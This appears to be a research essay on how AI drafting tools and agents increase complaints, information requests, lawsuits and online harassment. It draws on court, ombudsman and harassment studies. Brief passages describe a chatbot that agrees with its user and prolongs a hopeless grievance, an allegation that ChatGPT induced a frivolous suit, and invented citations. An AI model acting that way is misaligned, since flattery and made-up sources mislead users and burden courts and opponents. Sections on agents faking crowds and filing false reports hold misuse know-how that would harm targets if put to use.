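Public bodies in Britain also face a surge in AI-written complaints, the Guardian reported in November 2026, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). A senior caseworker in the Labour Party described them as a trickle in 2024 and estimated that AI now helps write half the emails her team receives. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* adds that the complaints have become longer as well as more numerous, and that some cite irrelevant or invented sources. *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI* (Lewis, 2026) reports that Rhondda Cynon Taf Council in Wales has noticed more complaints about its social services that were probably written with AI.

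People who read such letters all day are probably right about the style, but a change in style doesn't prove that more people are complaining, because people who would have complained anyway can also use chatbots. Official counts are better evidence, and they are mixed.

Anyone can make a freedom of information request to ask a public body for what it has on file. Transport for London (TfL) has had a record 4,769 such requests in a year, only 5% above the previous peak of 4,540 in the year to March 2024. According to TfL's *Freedom of Information Update* (2024), the earlier peak was partly due to London extending its charge on polluting vehicles. Requests about the charge rose from 385 to 698, accounting for more than a quarter of that year's total increase. Requests overall had also been recovering from a 30% drop during the pandemic. The number seems to have climbed again since September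 2024, when TfL expected only about 3,800 for the year.

In central government, by contrast, requests fell. The official bulletin *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) counted 20,592 requests from January to March 2026, 10% fewer than a year earlier and the lowest first-quarter total since 2023, although chatbots did not become less popular over that year. The trend may have been different for councils and hospitals, but a general surge in requests should have reached ministries too.

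The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law on these requests, writes in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI "may explain" the increase many authorities saw in 2025. Staff had told the ICO that AI-assisted requests can be very long and repetitive, ask for more, and make it harder to see what the person wants. Authorities must still answer them if they meet the legal requirements. The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) covers people who demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Such requests are closer to private quarrels, because anyone can send one to an employer or a club.

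A poll for the ICO suggests that chatbots also give people the idea of making information requests. Miller (2026), in *Freedom of Information in the news*, reports that about 12% of respondents had made one because an AI tool prompted them to. The share of all adults must be lower, because 12% would be more than six million people and central government receives around 80,000 requests a year. Many respondents may have been thinking of any question to a public body. An ICO director told members of parliament that he could not say definitively whether AI had caused the steep rise in complaints to the ICO.

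By December, Miller was asking whether AI or the Liberal Democrats generate more requests. A political party produces hundreds of requests without a chatbot when it puts the same question to every council. Authorities can't simply opt out of handling requests, whoever sends them. In the same week, one council faced enforcement action over its backlog, and the ICO reprimanded another public body for "suspending" a requester's rights.

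Two larger increases are in complaints that are free to file. Complaints to the Property Ombudsman, which handles disputes with British estate and letting agents, have reportedly risen by 50%, and complaints to the CFPB about fivefold. It makes sense that free complaints would grow faster than lawsuits that cost $405 each to file. But renters may also have had more to complain about, and American borrowers were falling further behind on their debts. Companies were also filing complaints in bulk for customers, for a share of the proceeds, long before chatbots. The totals don't separate these causes, so they can't show how much AI contributed.

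### Agentic flooding

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) tried to find out how common agentic flooding is. They define it as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and puts real strain on a service. They count ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents.

Their argument starts from the burdens of dealing with government. People have to learn what they are entitled to, fill in forms, gather documents, and put up with rejections and repeated phone calls. AI can reduce each of these burdens, and demand tends to rise when they fall. After Boston introduced an app for reporting problems to the city, reports rose by 33%. Many services have little spare capacity, and some are affordable only because many eligible people never apply. Some governments know this and keep the process difficult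 on purpose.

Schmitz and colleagues used language models to help search for surges in demand in 12 countries, starting with 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made the request easier, the demand had visibly changed, and an official or other credible source blamed AI. That left 84 cases in 11 countries. In 76 of them, requests had become longer or more complex, and in 50 their number had risen (42 showed both). In nearly all cases, people used chatbots to write text and did everything else by hand. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, saw their caseload rise by 55% in 2025 and attributed most of the increase to AI. Some submissions there ran to more than 4,000 pages.

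These cases can't prove that AI caused the surges, because the list includes only surges that had been blamed on AI. Only 25 of the cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge these limits and make no causal claim, but they argue that so many officials in different countries are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. Their mistakes might not be independent, though, because officials read the same news and may find it more comfortable to blame a new technology than their own backlog.

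The paper is more persuasive about which services are exposed. In the worst-hit ones, such as civil claims and objections to property tax valuations, a successful request was worth money or set off a process required by law, and little besides the difficulty of applying had limited how many people tried. Nobody had designed that difficulty as a restraint, but the services had relied on it. A writer in Computer Weekly imagined an agent appealing a council tax bill for one click and about 12p, which could leave little of that restraint.

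Schmitz and colleagues describe the strain on governments so far as moderate and do not expect them to collapse under the load, although Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* relayed a warning that authorities will soon run out of capacity unless they act quickly. The researchers worry most about how governments will respond. Fees, caps and compulsory appointments work within weeks, while redesigning a service can take years. A government caught unprepared will therefore probably make applying harder again, which deters poor and vulnerable people most. Australia has already considered bringing back fees for information requests. The researchers want governments to check which services are exposed before a surge arrives, so that they have time to build capacity, for example with automated triage, instead of resorting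 to fees and caps during the surge.

### Just claims, weak claims and hostile ones

A count of complaints doesn't distinguish between people with a good case who used to find complaining too much trouble, people who sincerely pursue a bad case, and people who mainly want to hurt somebody. Making it easier to complain is good when it helps the first group but bad when it helps the last.

Vermont has the clearest example of justified claims. Self-represented people there used to bring about 45 federal cases a year, and in fiscal 2024 they brought 1,121. Nearly all the new filers were immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration service to decide a delayed application, in some cases after two years or more. Online groups shared instructions, and one widely read guide recommended drafting the petition with Microsoft's free Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Shah and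 Levy regard these as legitimate individual cases, each with a real application and a real delay. The immigration service still has to answer each one, and Vermont's federal court is small.

The number of settlements more than doubled, which also suggests, though not reliably, that some of the new lawsuits had substance. As Rosenberg and Shavell showed, a defendant may settle a worthless claim when fighting it would cost more. Even with a constant success rate, more filings mean that more people win something. In the German social courts, for example, people who lose a benefit now contest the decision more often. Nothing suggests that each claimant's chances have improved, but if they hold steady, more claimants will receive money the state owed them.

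Dismissals, the usual measure of weak claims, probably overstate how many there are. Judges also dismiss cases because the plaintiff missed a deadline or chose the wrong court, so a tenant with a sound claim can lose by following a chatbot's wrong advice on procedure. In *The New Pro Se*, flagged complaints were dismissed more often, and the category that contributed most to the difference was "other dismissal", which does not specify the reason.

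Hostile claims hardly appear in these records, though court forms have no place to record spite. Schmitz and colleagues found mostly ordinary users acting in good faith. The exceptions included people who used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits in Brazil, which is fraud rather than revenge. A few organized campaigns filed information requests or challenges to voters' registrations in bulk. TfL attributed a rise in disputes over its answers, from 128 to 250 in a year, to "campaign" style requests, but a campaign against a road charge is political rather than vengeful.

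A complaint can also be both hostile and justified, as the rejected member's would be if the newsletter editor really did break the society's rules. The institutions most useful to that member, such as the society's committee and the editor's employer, publish no statistics either. The official counts would include only one complaint from the whole campaign, the one to the charity regulator. The records therefore show that effort used to hold back complaints in general, but not how much malice it held back.

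Better evidence would not be hard to collect. A regulator could take a few hundred complaints from 2021 and a few hundred from 2026, and have a language model rewrite them all in the same plain style. Experienced staff, without knowing the year of each complaint, could then judge whether it was justified and whether it seemed aimed at a person rather than a problem. Federal courts could start with a category they already track, which groups libel and slander with assault. People without lawyers were involved in 45% of those cases even before chatbots arrived.

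## Vexatious litigants, intimidation suits and lawfare

There have always been people and organisations that effort does not deter from pursuing a quarrel, either because they will spend any number of hours on it or because they can pay others to do the work. Their cases give some idea of how a quarrel develops when effort doesn't limit it. They also show what else used to hold such people back, and how well courts cope when nothing does.

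### Complainants who do not give up

Lester, Wilson and colleagues (2004), in *Unusually persistent complainants*, asked experienced staff at six Australian ombudsmen's offices, which take up complaints that people have failed to settle elsewhere, to fill in anonymized questionnaires about closed cases in which they considered the complainant unusually persistent. As a control for each case, the staff filled in the same questionnaire about the next person on the register of the same sex and similar age with a broadly similar complaint. The study covered 52 persistent complainants and 44 controls.

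| | Persistent | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Average time involved with complaints bodies | 35 months | 8 months |
| Sent more than ten letters | 60% | 9% |
| Sent letters of more than 100 pages | 25% | 3% |
| Made more than ten phone calls | 64% | 7% |
| Contacted at least four other agencies | 37% | 0% |
| Wanted someone dismissed or prosecuted | 43% | 11% |
| Wanted harsher revenge, such as public humiliation | 14% | 0% |
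| Complaint resolved when the case closed | 23% | 87% |

The letters and calls are weak evidence, since staff presumably picked these people because they wrote and called so much. Their aims are more informative. About 60% of each group asked for compensation, but the persistent complainants were much more likely to want punishment or public recognition of their struggle. An ombudsman can't provide either, so no offer could settle the matter. About half of the persistent complainants also threatened staff by telephone or in person, while none of the controls did.

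According to Mullen and Lester (2006), in *Vexatious Litigants and Unusually Persistent Complainants and Petitioners*, Australian agencies estimated that unusually persistent complainants made up less than 1% of all complainants but took up 15 to 30% of resources. These estimates were not based on timesheets. If the group were a full 1%, each member would use, on average, at least 17 times as much of an agency's time as an ordinary complainant. If that 1% used 20% of resources, ten more persistent complainants would add as much work as about 250 ordinary ones. An office could therefore absorb a fair increase in ordinary complaints but struggle with a small increase in persistent complainants.

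### What the pursuit costs them

The forensic psychiatrists Mullen and Lester describe a small businessman in his late forties who complained to his bank about errors in his mortgage documents. The errors were real but minor, and probably in his favour. When the bank rejected the complaint, he went to the banking ombudsman, stopped paying the mortgage and sued. Over the next year he complained to a human rights commissioner and a securities regulator, and sued again. His business failed as he gave the grievance all his attention, his marriage broke down and he went bankrupt. About four years after the first complaint, he made bomb threats to courts and banks. By then he also blamed his wife, the police and the prime minister.

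He is an extreme case, because Mullen and Lester's clinic mostly sees people sent by a court after threats or violence. In the ombudsmen's questionnaires, staff reported that, as far as they knew, 31% of persistent complainants had damaged their close relationships by pursuing their complaints and 29% had seriously damaged their finances, compared with 2% and 7% of controls.

This toll restrains people in two ways. Someone who sees their work suffering or their partner losing patience has a reason to stop, and most people presumably stop well before they lose the job or the partner. Those who carry on eventually run short of money, time and lawyers willing to act for them.

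An agent could lift much of that burden. The businessman could have run his firm while an agent wrote to the ombudsman and drafted the lawsuits. This might have saved the business, which would have helped him and his family. It would also have removed his most obvious reason to stop, and he could have taken on every agency he could think of.

How much harm an agent would spare a vexatious litigant depends on whether the harm comes from the hours spent on the case or from preoccupation with it. Mullen and Lester's patients could think about little else, and an agent that does the typing doesn't change that. Because it saves only time, it would probably protect the litigant's job better than their marriage.

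Other people also act as a restraint. Mullen and Lester argue that persistent complainants drift into extreme beliefs partly because they lack, or ignore, the common sense of family and friends. They recommend helping them find "face saving exits". An agent could do some of this by explaining early what an ombudsman cannot grant and suggesting a settlement worth taking. An agent that mostly agrees with its user would instead encourage the complaint for as long as the user wanted to discuss it.

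An insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI raises a similar worry. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, describes how Nippon Life settled a former employee's disability claim in January 2024 on terms that barred her from bringing it again. She later raised concerns about the settlement with her lawyer. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT then induced her to file a frivolous lawsuit, and accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. Whether or not these allegations are true, a lawyer who refuses a hopeless case spares the opponent as well as the client, and people who draft with a chatbot can file without consulting a lawyer.

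Agents also hide a warning sign. The persistent complainants' letters were full of capitals, repeated underlining and notes in the margins, and 42% misused legal terms, compared with 2% of controls. Lester and colleagues note that these oddities usually appear from the start, so staff could use them to spot people at risk of ruining themselves. A letter drafted by a chatbot contains none of them. This is partly fair to the complainant, since Mullen and Lester find that the original grievance almost always involves some injustice, and a readable letter gives it a better chance of being heard. But staff may take much longer to notice who needs different treatment.

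### Whether institutions create them

The psychiatric label for this behaviour, "querulous", has been misused. In 1977 a Finnish television salesman told the authorities that his employer was evading tax and selling on the black market. Nobody believed him, and when he tried to publicize the story, doctors diagnosed him with querulous paranoia and committed him for compulsory treatment. His allegations later proved entirely true. Mullen and Lester, who recount this case, exclude social reformers from their definition but admit that whistleblowers are particularly hard to tell apart from their patients.

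In evidence to the Parliament of Victoria (2008), a mental health legal centre objected to the revival of the concept. It said that few of its clients had been declared vexatious, but that opponents and officials threatened them with the label. It argued that lawyers could avoid much of the trouble by spending more time with people early on. If that is right, a patient and competent AI adviser might prevent some of these long campaigns.

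Lester and colleagues found no evidence that insensitive treatment at the start turns people into persistent complainants, though they had hoped to, since institutions could then fix it. Staff judged that other officials had properly handled only about half of the original complaints, both for persistent complainants and for the comparison group. But these judgments were second-hand, and nobody asked the complainants, so the legal centre's explanation remains open.

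### How courts restrict a vexatious litigant

Courts have tried to protect themselves from relentless litigants at least since a Prussian law of 1793. California's version dates from 1963, as Micheli (2023) notes in *What Happens with Vexatious Litigants in California?* Under *§ 391* of the California Code of Civil Procedure, a person is a vexatious litigant if any one of the following applies:

- In the past seven years, they have pursued at least five lawsuits without a lawyer, outside small claims court, that they lost or left pending for at least two years without justification and without a trial or hearing.
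- After finally losing a case, they repeatedly try, without a lawyer, to reopen the same dispute with the same opponent.
- While representing themselves in any lawsuit, they repeatedly file papers without merit, demand unnecessary evidence, or use other tactics that are frivolous or meant only to delay.
- A state or federal court has already declared them vexatious over substantially the same facts.
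- While under a domestic violence restraining order issued after a hearing, they bring a meritless lawsuit that harasses or intimidates the person whom the order protects.

The last rule, added in 2022, addresses what WomensLaw's *California Litigation Abuse* describes as a common way for abusers to keep abusing a partner.

In California, a defendant can ask the judge to make a vexatious litigant put down a deposit if the suit will probably fail. The judge can also issue a pre-filing order, which requires the litigant to get a presiding judge's permission before starting any new lawsuit in the state without a lawyer. The presiding judge grants permission only if the case seems to have merit and isn't meant to harass or delay.

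Judges need proof before they impose any of these measures. In *Holcomb v. U.S. Bank National Ass'n*, an appeal court found too little evidence that a plaintiff met the five-lawsuit rule. That rule also works best when each lawsuit takes a lot of work. Someone with an AI agent can overwhelm an opponent with papers in a single case, where only the rule on meritless papers is likely to apply.

Some states publish the names of people under such orders. North Dakota Courts' *Roster of Vexatious Litigants* grew from 17 pages in July 2025 to 21 in February 2026, though part of the growth could come from longer entries. Each entry includes the details of the order, so the roster probably lists dozens of people rather than hundreds, in a state of about 800,000.

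Individual cases suggest that pre-filing orders don't reliably stop vexatious litigants. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota imposed new sanctions on a man after two earlier restrictions had "proven inadequate". The US Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas restricted another man's filings in April 2026, and in July it issued a 32-page ruling on whether to hold him in contempt for persistent violations. Mullen and Lester reported in 2006 that attempts to exclude such litigants often failed, and that websites explained how to get around the orders.

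These examples are a biased sample, because courts write rulings about people who break an order, not about those who obey it. Clerks could settle the question by counting each listed person's filings in the year before and the year after the order. They would also have to count requests for permission to file. One North Dakota order stops a man from filing documents without a judge's permission but lets him apply for it. An AI agent can write such applications as easily as lawsuits, and a judge has to consider each one.

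### The Sauve case

The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* describes the case of Donald Sauve, a 69-year-old man in Minnesota who sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge in federal court after a divorce. Sauve wrote the first complaint by hand and asked for $275,000. The court dismissed it within a month for lack of jurisdiction.

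Three months later, Sauve filed a new, neatly typed complaint that he had prepared with ChatGPT and Claude. He added 50 filings, including a "Case Law Synthesis" of precedents that supposedly supported him. Court staff had to catalogue every filing and enter it in the public record. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case in a 14-page ruling and wrote that a plaintiff cannot "dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court" and expect it to find the arguments. He ordered that the court would shred without notice anything further from Sauve.

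AI made Sauve's case look better but did not strengthen it. Federal courts generally leave divorces to the states, and judges are immune from claims for damages over their rulings, so good drafting could not have won him most of what he wanted. But AI multiplied the work for everyone else. Without it, his next attempt might have given the court only a few more pages to dismiss a month later.

Sauve's two lawsuits would not have met California's five-lawsuit rule, although 50 filings in one of them might well have met the rule on meritless papers. Sauve, who was living in his car, said he would soon be producing filings fit for the Supreme Court. Schiltz's remedy takes unusually little work, because a clerk only has to recognize the name, but a shredded filing might one day contain a good claim. The remedy also works against only one known person at a time, so an order against Sauve does nothing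 about the next plaintiff. Schiltz has called the wider trend "an existential threat to the federal courts".

### Lawsuits in which money buys the effort

Companies and wealthy people can wear opponents down by paying lawyers to do the work. A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit meant to silence a critic through the cost of defending it. Suppose a property developer sues a resident over a critical leaflet, and each side's lawyers would charge $100,000 to take the case to trial. The developer can treat this as a business expense, but the resident might have to sell their home to pay it, so they will probably withdraw the leaflet whether or not it was accurate. Unlike the claimant in a nuisance suit, the developer doesn't need a settlement payment to benefit from suing.

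The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia was facing more than 40 libel suits when a car bomb killed her in 2017. The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe, a group of organisations that campaigns against intimidation suits, has recorded well over 1,000 such suits across Europe since 2010, with roughly 160 to 170 new ones a year recently. The true number is certainly higher, because the coalition counts only the suits it hears about, and many critics give in after a lawyer's letter. Even so, the recorded figure is small for a whole continent, probably partly because lawyers are expensive.

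Anti-SLAPP laws are meant to end these cases before the defence becomes ruinous. In California, a defendant can ask the judge to strike out the claim soon after receiving it. The defendant must show that the suit is about speech or petitioning on a public issue. The claimant must then show, with evidence, that they will probably win. The exchange of documents and testimony, often the most expensive part of an American lawsuit, normally stops until the judge decides. If the claimant fails, the case ends and the claimant pays the defendant's legal fees. In the leaflet example, a successful motion might cost the resident $20,000 instead of $100,000, and the developer would have to repay the $20,000.

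The European Union adopted a directive on SLAPPs in April 2024. It lets courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, order claimants to put up security for costs, and make them pay the defendant's expenses and a penalty. It also protects people in the EU from SLAPP judgments obtained outside it. Member states had until 7 May 2026 to write the directive into national law. But it covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, and most of the suits the coalition records are domestic. Defendants in domestic suits get these protections only where their national parliament has gone further than the directive requires.

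Cheap drafting could let people who cannot afford a law firm use this tactic. Judges could still dismiss their suits quickly under anti-SLAPP laws, but the threat of paying the other side's fees works best against claimants with money. A person with no savings can ignore a $20,000 order, leaving the resident to bear the cost of the motion. California's first three tests for vexatious litigants apply only to people acting without a lawyer, so a company represented by lawyers can lose any number of suits without meeting them. A person with few assets who uses an agent to sue just one critic could escape both the fee threat and the vexatious litigant rules.

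### Lawfare

Charles Dunlap, a US Air Force lawyer who later became a general, popularized the word "lawfare" in 2001. He defined it as using law as a weapon of war, and later as using or misusing law in place of ordinary military means. Dunlap considered the term neutral. In one of his examples, the American government bought up commercial satellite images of Afghanistan during the war there. The contract kept the images from the enemy without an attack on a satellite.

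Politicians in the United States and Latin America now use "lawfare" as an accusation, applying it to investigations and prosecutions they believe their rivals started to remove them from public life. Their opponents usually reply that the accused broke the law. Both can be right, since a prosecutor can bring a valid charge for a bad reason.

AI agents affect some kinds of lawfare far more than others. Anyone can file a civil suit, a records request, or a complaint to an ethics committee or a lawyers' disciplinary body, and the main obstacle is the work, much of which an agent can do. An agent doesn't give a private citizen the powers reserved for officials, such as indicting someone, searching a home or freezing a bank account. Between these cases are lawsuits that depend on wealth, because the litigant has to pay court fees, fund appeals and cover the cost of losing.

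But officials are short of time too. A prosecutor who wants to harm a rival first has to find an offence, and investigators take a long time to comb through years of tax returns and campaign accounts. If AI agents did the reading, a hostile official could check every rival for every technical violation. That would make an office much easier to misuse, even though its powers would be the same.

### A weapon for attackers or for their targets

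Easier legal drafting could let anyone use lawsuits as a weapon, as the rich already can, but it could also help the targets of rich litigants fight back.

There is decent evidence for optimism where an individual faces an institution. Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, reports a law firm's finding that employment lawsuits by people without lawyers rose by 49% in 2025. The defendant in these cases is normally an employer with its own lawyers. Tenants may have even more to gain. A 2017 law guarantees free lawyers to poor tenants facing eviction in New York, but a legal aid attorney quoted by The Decoder says up to half of them still come to court without one. Because these tenants are defendants, a tool that helps them respond does not start new disputes.

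Bloomberg Law's *Do-It-Yourself Lawsuits Aided by AI Are Clogging US Courts* (2026) describes a custody dispute between two ordinary people that reached the Supreme Court, where neither had a lawyer. The man, who had prepared many of his papers with ChatGPT, prevailed over his ex-wife, who had no more resources than he did. A single justice issued the order, which looked like the routine denials of long-shot emergency motions, so the win is weak evidence that ChatGPT made the difference.

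Mistakes do more harm to litigants who want to win than to those who want to wear somebody down. The target of a suit needs an accurate answer, and an invented precedent can lose it the case. An attacker who only wants to take up the target's time loses less, because the target has to check the invented precedents too. In Mealey's *Judge Finds More Likely Uses Of AI, Denies Reconsideration*, a court complains that a few clicks by the plaintiff had forced it and the defendants to "scour the record for inaccuracies". That plaintiff had apparently included fake cases by accident, but someone could do the same deliberately.

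Penalties for AI errors in court filings don't necessarily cover the other side's costs. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that the defence in an Oklahoma case asked for $7,000 for dealing with a filing that contained such errors, and the magistrate judge fined the plaintiff $500. The plaintiff was a former teacher with an arguable claim, so leniency was reasonable. But at the same rate, a malicious plaintiff could impose $14 of work on an opponent for every dollar of penalty.

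Drafting by AI agents therefore seems likely to help individuals most against employers, landlords and agencies, whose advantage came largely from paid labour. It looks more dangerous in disputes between private people, where the attacker's lack of time or money was the target's main protection. If the rejected member of the history society sued the editor, the editor would have no legal department to respond. The editor could use an agent to draft a defence, but would still have to check it and attend any hearing.

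## What harassment research says about effort

Most attacks on a person never reach a court, so researchers study them through surveys, interviews and data from social media platforms. They have learned a good deal about who suffers abuse and what form it takes, but have rarely measured how long attackers work at it or how long targets take to deal with it. Their findings still give some idea of which attacks the required effort used to prevent.

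### What each kind of attack takes

*SoK* (Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues, 2021) reviewed more than 150 research papers and news stories about online abuse and sorted the attacks into seven classes. The classes differ partly in which of four capabilities an attacker might need: deceiving an audience, deceiving an authority, amplifying the attack through many people or messages, and having privileged access to information, an account or a device. The last column below is an estimate of what a willing AI agent could take over, and is not part of the paper's classification.

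| Class | Example | What the attacker needs | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic content | Insults, threats | A way to send text or images | Nearly everything |
| Overloading | Thousands of hostile comments at once | Amplification | Nearly everything, unless the platform blocks the accounts |
| False reporting | Getting an innocent person's account suspended | Deceiving an authority | Write and file the reports |
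| Impersonation | A fake profile in the target's name | Deceiving an audience | Build and run the profile |
| Content leakage | Publishing a home address or an intimate photo | Privileged access to the material | Search public records, but not obtain a private photo |
| Surveillance | Putting spyware on a phone | Privileged access | Sort through what the spyware collects |
| Lockout and control | Shutting a partner out of their bank account | Privileged access | Little |

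Agents help attackers most with the first four classes, which mainly involve writing and sending things. The last two often depend on a relationship. A controlling partner who already knows the password can read someone's messages in seconds, so effort never offered much protection. Content leakage falls in between. Thomas and colleagues treat documents that are public but not widely available, such as court papers, as a partial case of privileged access. An agent that finds these documents gives a stranger some of the information that once required inside knowledge or days of searching.

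False reporting can take patience as well as writing. *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023) describes groups of attackers who lured people streaming live video on Twitch into breaking the site's rules, then collected the evidence and reported them. An agent could keep up that kind of conversation on its own, as it could for a scammer.

Spam was vulnerable because it relied on banks to handle its payments. Thomas and colleagues see no equivalent vulnerability in harassment, although false reporting fails if the authority checks the report properly.

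### How common the different kinds are

Thomas and colleagues also surveyed 50,000 people in 22 countries between 2016 and 2018. On average, 48% had experienced some online abuse, and 25% had experienced a form the researchers class as severe (the last five rows below). The survey predates the classification, so its questions do not match the seven classes.

| Experience | Share of people |
|---|---|
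| Receiving unwanted explicit content | 19% |
| Insults or unkind treatment | 16% |
| Offensive names | 14% |
| Stalking | 7% |
| Harassment or bullying for a sustained period | 5% |
| Impersonation by someone they knew | 5% |
| Physical threats | 4% |
| Spyware installed by someone they knew | 4% |

Abuse that takes seconds was about three times as common as sustained abuse. Among people who reported the milder forms, only 11% also reported sustained harassment. We would expect this if most people can't be bothered to keep harassing someone. But effort cannot be the whole explanation, since threats take no longer to type than insults and were only a quarter as common. Conscience and fear of the police presumably explain much of that difference.

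In the 12 countries surveyed in both 2016 and 2018, the share reporting any abuse rose from 45% to 49%. The Pew Research Center found in 2017 that 41% of Americans had experienced online harassment, and its 2021 study found the same share. PEN America's *Treating Online Abuse Like Spam*, a 2025 report written with Consumer Reports, cites the later study and adds that attacks were becoming more frequent and severe.

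Estimates of the level of abuse vary widely between surveys, even when the question wording is the same. In Thomas and colleagues' survey, 2% of Americans reported receiving physical threats online, compared with 10% in Pew's 2017 survey. All these figures predate ChatGPT, so they provide a baseline but can't be used to measure what AI has changed.

### How a crowd divides the work

Sustained abuse of one person becomes easy when enough people share the work. A second study with the main title *Hate Raids on Twitch* (Han, Seering and colleagues, 2023) uses the communication scholar Alice Marwick's term "networked harassment" for the abuse of one person by many people connected through social media.

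People who have been harassed online describe a similar sequence. Someone accuses the target of breaking a moral rule that a group cares about. An account with a large following repeats the accusation, and its followers send insults or threats. Each follower may spend only a minute on this. Many feel they are defending something, and joining in shows others which side they are on. Afterwards the target often avoids the subject or leaves the platform, so the group has enforced its rule on someone who may never have accepted it.

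Gamergate, which began in 2014, is the best-known example. A game developer's former boyfriend published a long account of their relationship. Readers used it to accuse her of sleeping with a journalist in return for good coverage, although the journalist had never reviewed her game. Participants said they were defending honest journalism. According to Thomas and colleagues, several women connected with the games industry received tens of thousands of messages threatening rape and death.

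Suppose there were 20,000 such messages and each took a minute to write. One person would need 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. If 5,000 people shared the work, each would spend four minutes. The total is far more work than the history society member would need for a whole campaign against the editor, but each participant's share would be too small to notice.

The work is probably spread unevenly. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist, told PEN America that a small number of people send a great deal of abuse and a medium-sized group send one abusive message in their lives. PEN America also cites a study of Reddit in which only 2.9% of the comments from abusive accounts were toxic.

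A crowd gathers only if many people care about the accusation, and this restrains private grudges. Hardly anyone outside the history society would be outraged that its newsletter turned down an article. The member who wrote it would have to find a more provocative accusation, perhaps that the editor had insulted war veterans, and get someone with a following to repeat it. But the need for an audience is a poor filter, because it favors accusations that make people angry, whether or not they are true. Someone with a justified but boring complaint cannot raise a crowd either.

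### When one person can imitate the crowd

Attackers were imitating crowds before language models were widely available. In the summer of 2021, they began using bots to flood Twitch streamers' chats with hateful messages. Han and colleagues recorded about 245 million chat messages on 9,664 popular channels over two weeks that September. They started with a list of suspicious accounts that Twitch users had compiled, then looked for near-identical messages from other accounts.

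They found 60 of these "hate raids". Half of the raided channels faced at least 32 bots, and in most raids all the messages arrived within 16 seconds. Tubefilter's *Twitch Is Suing The Users Allegedly Responsible For Organizing Hate Raids* reports that streamers and their moderators had to ban the accounts by hand, one at a time. At five seconds per account, banning 32 bots would take almost three minutes, ten times as long as a 16-second raid.

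The raids were quick, but building the tools for them took skill. PinkNews' *Twitch sues two trolls for ‘targeting Black and LGBT+ streamers’* (2021) reports that Twitch sued two pseudonymous users who, it said, could "generate thousands of bots in minutes". According to PC Gamer's *Twitch sues hate raiders*, the complaint also alleged that they kept developing their software to get around Twitch's defences.

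These imitation crowds were also crude. Nearly all the raids used anti-Black messages, although only about a tenth of the raided streamers were Black. Han and colleagues call this "canned hate" because the attackers sent much the same text to everyone. Still, the attackers seem to have chosen some targets by the labels streamers use to describe themselves. About 13.5% of raided streams carried an LGBTQIA+ label, compared with 2.4% of the others.

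Han and colleagues interviewed seven streamers, all of them Black or LGBTQ+, who described more personal, persistent attacks that were part of wider campaigns, often on several sites. Both accounts could be right, because the measurements covered only channels averaging at least 100 viewers, and nearly 99% of Twitch streams were smaller.

With a language model, an attacker can have each bot write in a different style and tailor its messages to the targeted streamer. Han and colleagues' search for near-identical messages would miss such a raid. The attacker also no longer needs an accusation that other people care about. The member of the history society could invent 200 readers who were furious about the newsletter.

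An employer who receives 200 angry emails could until now assume that a fair number of people were angry, even if they were wrong. If one person can send all 200, the employer can infer very little from the number. The target can't tell how many people are angry either, and may believe that a whole community despises them. Real people may then join in because the outrage looks widespread. An imitation crowd also doesn't get bored and move on like a real one.

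An imitation crowd is in one respect easier to deal with than a real one. Rules against harassment usually cover one person who contacts another repeatedly, so the members of a real crowd escape them if each sends a single message. The rules apply much more readily to someone who controls 500 false accounts. But the platform has to identify that person. Twitch said it hoped its lawsuit would help reveal who was behind the raids.

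### What it costs the target

Few researchers seem to have measured how many hours targets spend reading abuse, saving evidence, and reporting and blocking accounts. The total can be large. If the women attacked in the Gamergate example had spent 20 seconds on each of the 20,000 messages, it would have taken them about 111 hours in total.

Platforms add to the target's work. To block or report abuse, targets usually have to see it first, often repeatedly. Twitter did not put a button for reporting abuse in its app until 2013, seven years after launch. The anti-hate organisation ADL recommends that platforms let people report many messages at once, show them where each report is in the queue, and assign case managers to help them. These recommendations suggest that targets have been doing a lot of clerical work on their own.

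Some of the work of dealing with harassment falls on volunteers. During the Twitch raids, independent developers built moderation tools that tens of thousands of streamers adopted, and had to keep updating them as the attackers changed their methods. Squadbox, an experimental email tool, forwarded a person's mail from unknown senders to a group of friends, who sorted it before the person saw it. This spreads the work across more people but may not reduce the total.

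Researchers have better figures for the harm. In a survey by UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists, which PEN America cites, 73% of the women journalists who responded had experienced online abuse. About 26% reported effects such as depression, anxiety or loss of sleep, and 20% had suffered offline attacks connected to the abuse. Journalists who have been attacked may be more likely to answer the survey, so the rates for the whole profession could be lower.

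Many targets save time by withdrawing. They stop writing about a subject, close an account or leave their profession. A count of the hours they lost would show little harm, even though an attacker who wanted to silence them has fully succeeded.

### Hinduja's forecast

In 2023 Sameer Hinduja of the Cyberbullying Research Center argued that the manual effort harassment required had been limiting it. Attackers had to write one message after another, which took "at least some time, creativity, and effort", and generative AI could now automate that work. He expected AI to compile a detailed picture of a target in minutes, where a person might need days or weeks. He also thought it reasonable to assume that AI would speed up pile-ons and false reports that seemed to come from many users, though he had not yet seen a news story about this.

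Hinduja made a forecast without measuring how much harassment the need for effort had prevented. Later evidence partly supports him. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) examined misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It found that attackers mostly used language models to speed up their existing work, and that groups that appeared to act for governments used them to discredit political activists, among other things.

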